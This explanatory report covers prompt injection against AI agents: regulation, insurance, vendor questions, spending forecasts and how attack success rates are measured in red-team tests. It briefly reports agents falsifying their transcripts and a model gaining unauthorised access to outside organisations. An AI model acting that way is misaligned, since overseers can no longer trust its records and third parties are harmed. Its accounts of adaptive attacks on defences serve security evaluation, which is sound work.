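The EU's AI Act is binding, but its requirements depend on the system and the company's role. For systems the Act classes as high-risk, Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee and stop the system, and Article 15 requires resistance to outsiders who try to change its behaviour by exploiting its weaknesses. Prompt injection is plainly an attack of this kind. Software that screens job applicants is on the high-risk list, so these articles concern the maker of a CV-scoring system like the one in David C's example. An assistant that summarises a manager's email would not normally be on the list.

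The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those OpenAI and Anthropic develop. Makers of the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. According to *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026), these rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The duties for high-risk systems take effect later, so news about the rules for general-purpose models doesn't mean that the high-risk duties already apply to a buyer's own agent.

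The European Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, disclosed that the office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. The requests concern the Hugging Face break-in and a separate case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

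Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported on 6 December that the Commission could open formal investigations that month, and Faisal adds that the decision may slip into January. Both accounts rely on a Bloomberg report that cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. Even if the Commission goes ahead, the outcome is uncertain. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, and some argue that its research exemption excludes them. The timing is also awkward, because the Hugging Face break-in happened after the rules took effect but before the AI Office could enforce them.

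These cases put pressure on model developers, and only indirectly on the companies that buy from them. They concern the developers' own tests, and in OpenAI's case nobody had injected an instruction. An investigation could still help buyers if it led developers to publish more about how they contain and monitor their agents.

California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The complaint contains only allegations, and it will take a ruling or a settlement to show what, if anything, the case requires of other companies. If a court has to decide whether a company took reasonable care with an agent, the guidance from CISA, the NSA and NIST is an obvious standard for lawyers to cite. That voluntary guidance could then gain some legal force without a new statute.

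### Why insurance is difficult

Insurers usually price a risk from past claims, but prompt injection has few known victims, so they have little data to use. They can refuse the risk, charge extra for the uncertainty, or ask what controls the customer has. These incentives make insurers likely to ask about controls, but we can't infer from them what a particular policy covers.

Policy wording matters because a hijacked agent doesn't look like a conventional break-in. If a hijacked assistant forwards confidential email from its owner's account, it might be unclear whether a policy that covers losses from "unauthorised access" applies. The same problem arises if an attacker causes an agent to make a payment that it was authorised to make. Before deploying the agent, a company can ask its insurer for a written answer on both cases and on any exclusion for losses caused by AI. If the insurer makes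 cover conditional on controls such as human approval of payments, the company also needs to keep those controls running, since it could lose its cover if someone switches off an inconvenient approval step.

### What a security team asks a vendor

The six cyber agencies wrote parts of their guidance for buyers, and suggest that organisations consult it when choosing agents. Security teams can ask vendors the questions below, which are based on the agencies' recommendations and those of NIST, the NSA and CISA.

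| Subject | Questions for the vendor | Guidance behind them |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | What can the agent read, change and send by default? Can we limit each of these to one task? Does the system check permission before every action, or only at the start? | Australian Signals Directorate |
| Logs | Do the logs show every tool call, what it returned and any change in privileges? Can a person read them? Can the agent alter them? | Australian Signals Directorate |
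| Test results | Who attacked the agent, and with which tools and permissions switched on? Do you repeat the tests when the model changes? | Australian Signals Directorate |
| Incident notice | How soon will you tell us about an incident that affects us? Where do we report one to you? | NIST, NSA and CISA |
| Shutting off | Who can stop the agent, and how fast? What happens to its credentials and unfinished tasks? | NIST, NSA and CISA |

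The answers about permissions are the easiest to verify, because the customer can often inspect the settings and test them. They also tend to matter most. Narrower access, for example, would have prevented the GitLost leak. A security team should also ask who decides when an action needs human approval. The agencies want the system's designers or operators to decide this, never the agent. Their examples of actions that need a person's consent include deleting important records and sending data out over the network.

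Test results need more caution. The agencies warn that small changes in wording can change the results of current evaluations, and that these evaluations only partly capture real conditions, which makes reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". A low attack success rate in the vendor's own laboratory may be a poor guide to the security of an agent that the customer has connected to different tools. Customers can more usefully ask for a test of the configuration they will run, preferably by an outside party, with a description of the attacks tried and the ones that succeeded.

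If an agent runs in the vendor's cloud, as in the ShadowLeak demonstration, its logs are on the vendor's computers. The customer therefore needs access to them, and the contract should state how long the vendor keeps them. The agencies also recommend that agents have no write access to logs. This precaution is relevant even for an office assistant, because some of the agents in the OpenAI incident had learned to falsify their transcripts.

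In an incident-notice clause, the definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. A vendor that adopted the October guidance's definition of a "control incident" could truthfully report no incidents in a year when attackers had repeatedly hijacked its agents through injected text. The contract should name prompt injection and cover successful attacks on the vendor's other customers when the same weakness affects the buyer. It should also cover near-misses, which NIST, NSA and CISA define separately because they can reveal gaps in controls before anyone is harmed.

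A shut-off control is only useful if somebody is prepared to use it, and in June OpenAI's staff let their test continue after an alert. The October guidance recommends agreeing in advance what counts as an incident and how to rate its severity, and holding drills. A buyer can ask the vendor to take part in a drill. For example, an employee could report that the agent is sending out confidential files on a Saturday night, and the team would measure how long it takes to stop the agent, revoke its access and find out what it sent.

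## How much do companies spend, and on what?

Published budgets do not show how much companies spend on stopping prompt injection. A company might buy a filter for its chatbot, pay engineers to narrow an agent's permissions, and subscribe to an office assistant that includes some protection. It would probably record these costs under separate headings, none specific to prompt injection. The closest figure is a forecast by the research firm Gartner for a wider market it calls "securing AI", meaning software that protects a company's own AI systems. Gartner expects that market to reach about $2.8 billion in 2026, a little over 1% of all spending on information security.

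### What the "securing AI" market contains

Gartner (2026) published the forecast on 26 August. The company expects spending to rise by 69% in 2027 and to reach nearly $7.7 billion in 2028. The announcement names four segments but barely defines them, so the descriptions below follow common industry usage.

| Segment | What the money buys | 2026 ($ million) | 2027 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI application security | Testing and live protection for AI applications that a company builds or runs, including filters for injected instructions | 508 | 851 |
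| AI usage control | Limits on which AI tools employees use and what data they put into them | 433 | 749 |
| AI governance platforms | An inventory of AI systems, with policies, risk assessments and compliance records | 275 | 462 |
| AI gateways | A checkpoint between applications and models that can log, limit and filter requests | 251 | 429 |
| Other | No breakdown | 1,368 | 2,292 |
| Total | | 2,835 | 4,783 |

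About 48% of Gartner's 2026 market total falls under "other", which has no public description. That is more than twice the size of application security, which Gartner calls the largest category.

Injection filters fall mainly under application security and gateways, two segments forecast to total $759 million in 2026. Both segments also cover unrelated work, such as capping a company's bill for model use, and some filters may be counted under "other", so this total is not an estimate of spending on prompt injection. The forecast covers software and platforms, so it would miss the time a company's own engineers spend removing an agent's unnecessary permissions. It may also miss protection included in the price of an assistant. The true figure could be well below $2.8 billion or, with engineers' time included, above it.

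Gartner also predicts that by 2029 more than half of successful attacks on AI agents will exploit access-control weaknesses and prompt injections. The prediction combines the two, so it doesn't help companies decide how to split a budget between permissions and filters.

Usage control is the fastest-growing segment, at 73% in 2027, but it mostly addresses data leaks by employees rather than attacks such as prompt injection. Much of the new money is meant to stop employees pasting confidential files into a chatbot. In a survey by the market research firm ETR (2026), 36% of security leaders said their hardest data-protection problem was keeping sensitive data out of AI prompts, twice as many as chose any other problem.

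### How it compares with other security spending

Gartner reserves its full forecasts for clients, but an industry analyst summarises them on a personal blog, Software Strategies Blog. According to the post *Security vendors are outgrowing Gartner’s 12.7% forecast*, Gartner's September forecast puts all information security spending at $247.5 billion in 2026 and $276.1 billion in 2027. Securing AI would make up 1.1% of the total in 2026 and 1.7% in 2027. An older public forecast, from Gartner (2025), put the 2026 total at $240 billion.

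Gartner did not include spending on securing AI in its security forecast until June 2026. Software Strategies Blog's *Gartner’s AI security forecast exposes 162x services growth that still trails software* reports that Gartner raised its estimate of total security spending in 2030 by $19.5 billion in that edition. The estimate for the segment that now includes securing AI rose by $20.3 billion, while the rest of the forecast fell slightly. Most of the increase therefore seems to come from a change in what Gartner counts.

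Figures for "AI security" are often far larger because they include security products that use AI. In its May forecast of AI spending, Gartner (2026) estimated "AI cybersecurity" at $51.3 billion for 2026 and $86.0 billion for 2027. In November, it raised its 2027 forecast for AI as a whole by more than half a trillion dollars but left the AI cybersecurity figures roughly unchanged, according to *Gartner预测：2027年全球人工智能支出将突破4万亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Gartner defines securing AI as protecting models, applications and their use inside a company, while the rest of AI cybersecurity uses AI to detect and respond to threats, according to Tarre (2026) in *Gartner sees securing AI market hit USD $4.8bn in 2027*.

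About $48.5 billion of the 2026 total is for AI used in defence, or $17 for every dollar spent on protecting AI itself. Most of this is existing spending on products such as firewalls and endpoint protection, which now come with AI built in. A vendor that quotes $51 billion as the market for its injection filter is overstating even the broader market for securing AI about eighteenfold.

Software Strategies Blog's *$26B in identity deals closed in 2026 as Palo Alto Networks* compares other forecasts, which are similar for 2026 but very different for 2030. MarketsandMarkets estimates $3.09 billion for 2026, close to Gartner's figure, but the agreement is partly coincidence because MarketsandMarkets also counts services and tools for checking how well AI systems work. For 2030, Dell'Oro Group forecasts nearly $8 billion and Gartner $16.4 billion. The 2026 figures are good enough for a sense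 of scale, but the 2030 figures depend mostly on each firm's assumed growth rate.

The same blog compares Gartner's $16.4 billion with the $1.08 trillion that Gartner expects companies to spend on agentic software in 2030, and calculates that companies will spend $66 on such software for every dollar they spend on securing AI. This ratio doesn't show that companies spend too little on security. An agent's price is a poor guide to the damage it could do, and some of the best protections, such as removing a tool the agent doesn't need, cost little.

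### What buyers say they spend

Surveys of security managers give higher shares than Gartner's 1.1%, at least partly because they cover more kinds of spending. McKinsey's *Securing the agentic enterprise*, published in March 2026, draws on the firm's survey of people who buy security products, as well as interviews and other research. It projects that AI's share of security budgets will rise from about 4% to 15% within three years. The article describes this as spending on "AI solutions", but McKinsey's *AI agents raise cybersecurity stakes*, which presents the chart of this projection, refers to products built specifically to manage AI agents and says they could take up to about 15% of budgets by 2029.

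The largest shares in McKinsey's chart go to identity management, compliance and data protection. Gartner may count much of this in other categories, which would help explain why its 2030 forecast for securing AI is only 4.4% of security spending. McKinsey expects total budgets to grow by just 2.5% a year. If they grew at that rate and agent security reached 15% of them, spending on everything else would have to fall by about 5% over the three years. McKinsey wrote the article for security companies looking for growth, and 15% is best treated as the top of a range.

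Arkose Labs, which sells protection against fraud and automated attacks, surveyed 300 security leaders for a March 2026 report. They said they spent about 6% of their security budgets on risks from AI agents, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Agentic AI Threats Surge Ahead of Security Spending, New Research Finds* (2026). This category seems to include hostile agents operated by outsiders as well as a company's own agents. Almost all respondents (97%) expected a serious incident caused by an AI agent within a year, which is evidence that Arkose's potential customers are worried but only weak evidence about the risk itself.

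*AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending* (Jones, 2026) reports that security budgets range from about $1 million at companies with revenue of up to $100 million to more than $30 million at companies with revenue above $10 billion. At Gartner's 1.1%, a company with a $1 million security budget would spend about $11,000 a year on securing AI, and one with a $30 million budget would spend about $330,000. At Arkose's 6%, they would spend $60,000 and $1.8 million. These amounts are rough calculations, not survey findings, but $11,000 would pay for a few weeks of an engineer's time at most.

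Jones's figures come from a September 2026 survey by the research firm IANS and the recruiter Artico Search. About seven in ten security chiefs named AI as their top priority for new spending. However, one of the two main uses they had in mind was automating their own security work with AI. Their budgets had grown by only 5%, and respondents to ISG's *2026 Cybersecurity Study* (2026) reported the same average increase. Of ISG's respondents, 58% said their budgets were too small to deal with AI-related risks.

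These increases are well below the 12.7% growth that Gartner forecasts for all security spending in 2026. McKinsey says engineering and product departments increasingly pay for security themselves, so a survey of security chiefs may miss part of the growth. Vendor surveys can also encourage optimism. Exabeam, which sells security monitoring, commissioned a survey of 750 IT decision-makers, and 74% of their organisations expected budgets to grow by at least 10% in 2026 (Tarre, *AI drives cyber budgets yet remains first on the chop list*, February 2026). Respondents named AI both as the main reason for the increase and as the first thing they would cut.

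### How many companies have agents, and controls for them

Estimates of how many companies use agents vary widely. In a 2025 survey of security chiefs by Team8, an investment firm that backs security start-ups, nearly 70% of enterprises had agents in production and two-thirds were building them in-house, according to The Hacker News (2026). Team8 counted "any system that can answer and act" as an agent, a definition that includes many chatbots. In a poll of 147 technology leaders at a Gartner webinar in May 2025, only 28% had deployed any agents, and most of those had fewer than a dozen (Gartner, 2025). Neither sample represents companies in general.

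Whichever estimate is closer, more companies use agents than have controls for them. BCG, the consultancy, surveyed about 300 cybersecurity leaders around the world as they planned their budgets into 2027. It found that 41% had a formal policy for governing AI, 23% monitored or logged their agents, and fewer than 20% had prompt injection detection. ETR's survey of 517 security leaders, published in March 2026, found that 20% had no controls specific to agents and only 3% had deployed such controls broadly in production.

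BCG's 20% probably understates how many companies have some protection. Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, includes a classifier that checks for injections before input reaches the model, even if a customer's security chief doesn't count that as a defence the company has adopted. The 23% for monitoring is more worrying, because a company without logs can't find out afterwards whether an injection succeeded.

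BCG also reports that leaders who had adopted more of these controls were far less likely to report serious harm from exploited AI weaknesses or from data leaking into AI tools. The controls may have helped, but companies with more of them probably have better security teams, which might have avoided the harm anyway. A company that monitors its agents is also more likely to notice harm, which would make the controls look less effective than they are. The survey can't separate these effects. BCG's finding that 89% of companies faced "AI-enabled" attacks isn't evidence about prompt injection, because the phrase refers to attackers who use AI.

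More than 75% of McKinsey's respondents wanted protection against manipulation of what an AI system reads. In ETR's survey, 59% of respondents planned to spend more on protecting language models and generative AI, which put that category ahead of cloud security for the first time. One reason fewer have bought anything, according to McKinsey, is that about 30% of its respondents were not confident that their existing vendors could deal with these risks.

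### The forecast for guardian agents

"Guardian agent" is Gartner's term for an AI system that supervises other AI agents and can block or redirect what they do. In June 2025, Gartner predicted that guardian agents would account for at least 10% to 15% of the agentic AI market by 2030. IT Brew (2026) reported in March that Gartner estimates businesses spend less than 1% of their agentic AI budgets on guardian agents.

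The prediction is hard to reconcile with Gartner's other numbers. Ten per cent of the $1.08 trillion forecast for agentic software in 2030 would be $108 billion, more than six times what Gartner expects companies to spend on securing AI that year. The two forecasts are consistent only if the 2025 prediction referred to a much smaller market. For example, Gartner expects $78 billion of spending in 2030 on agents that work across software from several vendors, and 10% to 15% of that would be about $8 billion to $12 billion. Guardian agents also review AI output for accuracy and acceptable use, so some of the money would not be for security. Until Gartner publishes the predicted share and the market forecast on the same basis, multiplying them won't give buyers or investors a reliable figure.

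In a later, bolder prediction, Gartner expects independent guardian agents to replace about half of the security systems that now protect agents' activities, in more than 70% of organisations, by 2029. The prediction is from its February 2026 market guide, as summarised in ai-era.pages.dev's *Gartner Market Guide for Guardian Agents (Feb 2026)*. There are few such systems to replace so far, since only 3% of ETR's respondents run agent-specific controls broadly in production.

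### Acquisitions and funding

Large security firms are entering the market by buying AI security vendors. Avivah Litan, the Gartner analyst who has done much of the firm's work on guardian agents, told IT Brew that CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Check Point were all buying vendors that were moving into guardian agents. Two makers of guardrails, which check what goes into a model or what it is about to do, now have larger owners. Frontier's *Your AI Policy Can't Stop an Agent* (2026), a November review of the market, lists Lakera with Check Point and CalypsoAI with the network company F5.

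The best-documented acquisition price is for Koi Security. Palo Alto Networks completed the purchase in April 2026 and recorded a price of $231 million in its quarterly filing, according to Software Strategies Blog. By October, Palo Alto Networks was selling a product built on Koi's technology to protect agents on employees' computers.

Companies have spent much larger sums buying makers of identity products, which control which people and programs may use which systems. Palo Alto Networks closed its purchase of CyberArk in February 2026 in a deal valued at $25 billion, and the data security company Cyera completed a $1 billion purchase of Oasis Security in September. Both buyers said AI agents were a reason. But CyberArk manages privileged access for people and machines of every kind, so most of the $25 billion was for a business that would exist without agents. Proofpoint's pending $6.3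 billion purchase of Varonis, another data security company, should not be treated as spending on agents alone either. The website claw-times.pages.dev puts Cisco's purchase of Astrix, which manages the identities of software and agents, at $400 million, but that figure is unconfirmed.

Investors are also funding start-ups on a scale that looks large beside the market. Six companies raised $790 million between 29 July and 14 October 2026:

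| Company | Amount raised ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Cyera | 400 |
| Onyx Security | 113 |
| HiddenLayer | 100 |
| MIND | 72 |
| Reco | 55 |
| Harmonic Security | 50 |

Cyera, which began as a general data security company, accounts for half of this. The other five raised a combined $390 million. Software Strategies Blog reported in March that ten start-ups in agent security had raised a total of $3.6 billion since they were founded, more than Gartner expects all customers to spend on securing AI in 2026. Comparing several years of investment with one year of sales exaggerates the gap, but investors are clearly paying for growth that hasn't happened yet.

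Large vendors may give away what some of these start-ups sell. Runlayer raised $11 million in November 2025 to build a gateway for tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol. By March 2026, Cisco had announced controls for the same protocol inside an existing product. Gartner expects established vendors to keep their lead in gateways and governance platforms, which build on systems that companies already own. It expects start-ups to move into application security and usage control, and larger firms to buy many of them. A company that chooses a start-up's product should therefore ask what would happen to the product and the contract if the start-up were acquired.

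### Should the agent's vendor supply the controls?

Gartner recommends a supervising layer that is independent of the vendors whose agents it monitors, mainly because each vendor's safeguards cover only its own cloud. Most agent platforms are adding their own supervision, but a company might use one vendor's office assistant, another's coding agent and several agents it built itself. With only built-in controls, its security team would have to write the same rule several times and would have no single system showing what all the agents were doing. If Team8 is right that two-thirds of enterprises build agents in-house, many have at least one agent for which no outside vendor is responsible.

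Independence also matters when the agent's vendor has made the mistake. Before the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff had let the test continue after an alert. The outside investigators later had to use a model that had taken part in the attack to read most of the transcripts. A supervisor from another company, running on another company's model, would be less likely to share the agent's faults or to have a commercial reason to excuse them.

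Cato Networks, which sells network security, promotes Gartner's guide on its website and repeats the advice to prioritise guardian agents that are independent of agent platforms. Buyers will hear this advice most often from vendors of independent products, who profit from it, but that doesn't make it wrong.

The argument for built-in controls is that an agent's maker has access that outsiders lack. The maker can retrain the model, change its tools and check content before the model processes it. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, and Anthropic stopped one leak by removing its fetching tool's ability to follow certain links. No outside product could have made either change. A monitor on the customer's network would have missed ShadowLeak because the attack ran on OpenAI's servers. An independent supervisor can watch an agent in someone else's cloud only if the vendor gives it a record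 of the agent's actions, and can block an action only if the vendor lets it intervene first.

A separate supervisor also adds cost and risk. Gartner itself warns, according to IT Brew, that guardian agents could introduce new errors and vulnerabilities, so they need supervision too, including live monitoring and logs that nobody can alter. Many buyers also prefer fewer suppliers. In ETR's survey, the share of organisations expecting to add security vendors fell from 51% in 2024 to 35% in 2026, and BCG found that most security chiefs had already consolidated vendors in 18 of the 24 product categories it tracks.

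BCG's respondents said they preferred to buy security tools with built-in AI from leading AI laboratories, closely followed by established security platforms such as CrowdStrike and Microsoft. Start-ups were far behind. The question concerned tools that use AI for security, so the preference may not extend to the controls that laboratories build into their own agents. A security chief might buy a tool for finding software flaws from OpenAI and still want another company to help monitor OpenAI's agents.

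McKinsey advises security companies to build agent controls into their core platforms, such as those that manage identities or protect employees' computers, instead of selling isolated tools. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Gartner's position, because a product of this kind from Palo Alto Networks would still be independent of Anthropic or OpenAI. The conflict arises with a company like Microsoft, which sells both agents and Agent 365, a product for managing them.

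In *The Autonomous Enterprise Demands a New Cybersecurity Architecture*, the consultancy Avasant takes a middle position, in which AI laboratories make models safer, platform companies secure the agents' execution, and security vendors protect the systems around them. This division of labour is sensible, but it doesn't tell a company with $11,000 to spend where to begin. A company that gets nearly all its agents from one supplier will probably gain more from using that supplier's controls properly and keeping its own copy of the logs than from buying an independent product. The argument for an independent product is much stronger when a company has agents from several suppliers, provided those suppliers let the product see each tool call and stop the call before it runs.

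## How is resistance measured, and what do current agents score?

Testers measure an agent's resistance to prompt injection by attacking it many times and reporting an attack success rate. That rate depends heavily on who attacks and how the testers count. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report it issued with Claude Fable 5.1, gives two results for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5. An attacker using a fixed stock of known attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time when allowed 15 attempts. An automated attacker that had trained on the test's own coding scenarios succeeded in 91% of single attempts. Both figures can inform a buyer who knows how they were produced, but neither is the probability that someone will hijack a particular company's agent.

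### Attempts, scenarios and repeated attempts

In a test scenario, the agent has an ordinary task, such as checking a mailbox. The attacker controls some of the text the agent will read and wants it to take a particular harmful action. An attempt is one trial of one piece of text. Testers can then report:

- success per attempt, which is the number of successful attempts divided by all attempts
- success per scenario, which is the share of scenarios where at least one attempt succeeded
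- success within k attempts, which is the chance that an attacker with k attempts at a scenario succeeds at least once

The success rate per attempt can be far lower than the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, describes a test in which an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Only 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but the attacker succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios, or about a third. A vendor could truthfully advertise either figure. Because every scenario got 200 attempts, the second figure is also the success rate within 200 attempts.

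The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, ran the competition that included the missed-deadline email. Participants could try an attack and see the agent's reply before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. Dziemian and colleagues divided the 8,648 successes by all 271,588 attempts, which gives 3.2%. Dividing by the 67,634 submissions would have given 12.8%.

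### From one attempt to fifteen

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If attempts are independent, meaning the result of one doesn't affect the others, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^k.

The July card provides a check on this formula because it reports attack success within one attempt and within 15 on Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection benchmark. That version of the benchmark had 28 scenarios and 1,130 stored attacks, chosen because they worked on several models. Against Opus 5, 0.2% of single attempts succeeded, so the formula predicts 1 − 0.998^15, or about 3.0%, within 15. The reported figure was 2.0%. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.1% of single attempts succeeded, which predicts about 38%, but the reported figure was 20.0%. Rounding can't explain the difference, since even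 a true rate of 0.15% for Opus 5, the lowest that rounds to 0.2%, would give a prediction of 2.2%.

The formula's estimate is too high because some scenarios are harder to attack than others. Suppose a model's 3.1% average came from ten scenarios, nine of which never failed and one of which failed in 31% of attempts. An attacker with 15 attempts at each would almost certainly break the weak one, so the success rate within 15 attempts would be 10%. If all ten scenarios failed in 3.1% of attempts, the rate would be 38%. GPT-5.6 Sol's 20.0% lies between these two figures.

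Anthropic's July test of computer use, in which the agent operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, is a more extreme case. Opus 5 failed in 15 of 2,800 attempts. The formula, applied to that average rate, predicts that an attacker with 200 attempts would break 66% of the scenarios. The attacker broke only one of 14, or 7%, because all 15 failures were in the same scenario.

Stored attacks also tend to resemble one another, so a model that resists one will probably resist its near-copies. The formula is therefore a reasonable rough ceiling for a fixed set of attacks, but a human attacker who learns from each failure could do better than it predicts. In Gray Swan's competition, successes against each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

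### The competition behind the benchmark

The benchmark builds on a three-week competition with a $40,000 prize fund, which Gray Swan designed with AI companies and government institutes in Britain and the US. The 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. The published results exclude four scenarios from a trial round, leaving 37. Attacks succeeded in from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every model failed in at least one scenario, with Opus 4.5 failing in 13 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. These models are now several generations old, but the competition is still the best public evidence on such attacks.

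In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a separate judge scored the agent's visible reply from 0 to 10 to enforce the rule about hiding the attack. An attempt counted only if it passed both checks, which lowers the headline rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the check on the reply, which gives its headline rate of 8.5%. For a company worried about unauthorised payments, the 16% matters more, because the money leaves whether or not the user notices.

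Attacks succeeded most often in tool use, at 4.8% of attempts overall, compared with 3.1% in computer use and 2.5% in coding. The order varied by model, and Opus 4.5 was most vulnerable in computer use. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training affect its resistance more than its raw capability does. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a test of difficult science questions, but attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often.

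The researchers then replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The few attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. None of those collected against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A benchmark made of attacks on weak models will therefore make a strong model look more resistant than it is. One family of nearly identical texts succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models, so attackers don't always have to tailor their text to the target.

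The absolute rates are less informative than the comparisons, because participants chose which scenarios and models to attack, and a few skilled people produced many of the successes. Most of the models also ran without "thinking" (writing out their reasoning before acting), and this affects the results.

### Why a fixed test goes stale

Developers train their models against known attacks, so benchmarks become less informative as they age. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), which introduces an automated attacker, reported on 15 July that the company's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests, meaning that they scored too well for the tests to tell them apart. Nine days later, Anthropic's card reported that attackers could beat GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time on Gray Swan's newer benchmark. Anthropic had just retired an older Gray Swan benchmark because Claude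 models had scored at or near its maximum for several releases.

A defence can look stronger than it is because its designers usually test it on attacks that existed before the defence did, whereas a real attacker can study the defence and adapt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of them, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers tuned their attacks to each defence, using automated search and human testers, and the success rate rose above 90% against most of the 12.

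*AutoDojo*, published in June 2026, also tested ten defences against adaptive attacks. Adapting the attacks raised their success rate against one detector from 0% to 28.0%. That is a much smaller rise than most of those Nasr and colleagues found, and a detector that still stops most adapted attacks may be worth having. But a buyer could not have predicted the 28.0% from the original score.

Anthropic's tests show the same thing with models. For coding and computer use, Anthropic uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from which of its attacks work. The September card gives coding results for the original Shade and for a stronger version trained for longer and on more varied attacks. All models in the table had thinking switched on and ran without Anthropic's prompt injection probes.

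| Model | Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | Original Shade, per attempt | Stronger Shade, per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | 9.26% | 56.87% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | 9.70% | 86.87% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | 2.68% | 90.93% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% (July version) | 0.3% | 19.47% |

The four models rank differently from test to test, so buyers have no single ranking to rely on. Opus 5 looks much safer than Fable 5.1 against the original Shade but much less safe against the stronger version. Sonnet 5 is the most resistant of the four to both versions, though it did worse than Opus 5 on the stored attacks in July.

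Anthropic fairly calls the stronger attacker "highly permissive". The attacker trains on the same 40 scenarios it is later tested on, and it gets 200 attempts at each. An outsider would normally know much less about the target and would risk detection with each attempt. But Shade may still be too weak in one respect, because Gray Swan trained the original version against earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged against the new ones. An attacker who could practise on the current model might do better.

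### What the September scores measure

The score for Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September. By then, Gray Swan had run further competitions and changed the benchmark, which now had 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Anthropic had also begun to require outside testers to leave on its blocking classifiers, which look for dangerous requests about hacking or biology and can pass them to an older model to answer. The new attacks are probably the main reason for the rise, because Gray Swan found that these handovers did not make the two Fable models easier to attack on this benchmark.

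Handovers strongly affected the results of the Shade coding test. The attack success rate against Opus 5 rose from 0.56% in July to 2.68% in September, when 57% of the requests sent to Opus 5 went to the older Opus 4.8. The rate against Sonnet 5, which had no handovers, stayed at 0.3%. For Fable 5.1, 95% of requests went to Opus 4.8, so the 9.26% success rate mostly measures the older model. The stronger Shade had no success in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

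A safeguard against hacking had therefore increased exposure to prompt injection. Anthropic says it is working on how the classifiers interact. Fable 5.1 should not be credited with a perfect record, because the requests it answered were not a random sample, and the classifier may have removed the ones most likely to succeed. Customers also get the whole system, including the handovers to Opus 4.8. A company whose agents rarely do anything that resembles hacking should see fewer handovers. In the computer-use test, only 10% of Fable 5.1's requests went to Opus 4.8.

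The September card also corrects an error. Gray Swan discovered that earlier runs labelled "without thinking" had used thinking. In July, thinking had seemed to make little difference to Opus 5's resistance in computer use. With the correct settings, 5 of 2,800 attempts succeeded with thinking (0.18%) and 100 of 2,800 without it (3.57%). A company that switches thinking off to save money or time may lose much of the resistance it expected.

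Some of the best scores are based on very few successful attacks. Fable 5.1's result on Gray Swan's benchmark comes from five successes in 7,124 runs. In computer use, attackers succeeded twice in 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 and five times against Opus 5, a difference that Anthropic attributes to noise. Small differences between leading models on tests like these are a poor reason to buy one over another.

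Results for one kind of work may not apply to another. In July, Claude Mythos 5 and Opus 5 had similar results on Gray Swan's benchmark, where attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.6% and 2.0% of the time, respectively. But in Anthropic's browser test with safeguards off, single attempts succeeded 29.7% of the time against Mythos 5 and 3.70% of the time against Opus 5. The benchmark would therefore have been little help in choosing between the two models for a browsing agent.

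Agents have still become more resistant. In early 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat reported that 17.8% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in computer use, without safeguards. Later versions of the test may have differed, but the July card compares two models on the same version, and the attack success rate fell from 7.14% for Opus 4.8 to 0.54% for Opus 5.

### Newer models

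Anthropic has released several models since Fable 5.1, including Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model performed similarly to Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the card. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic's announcement from the same day, makes the stronger claim that the model is more resistant than Opus 5. The card also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in at least some circumstances, which the announcement's summary of the model's safety omits. When users themselves made malicious requests, Opus 5.5 had the lowest refusal rate of the models Anthropic tested. A model can get better at resisting a stranger's hidden instructions while getting worse at refusing a user's open malicious requests.

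Cheaper models are improving too. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026), published in October, covers Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic designed for quick, repetitive work. Such a model suits an office assistant that sorts thousands of emails, so its resistance may matter more to many companies than that of the most capable model.

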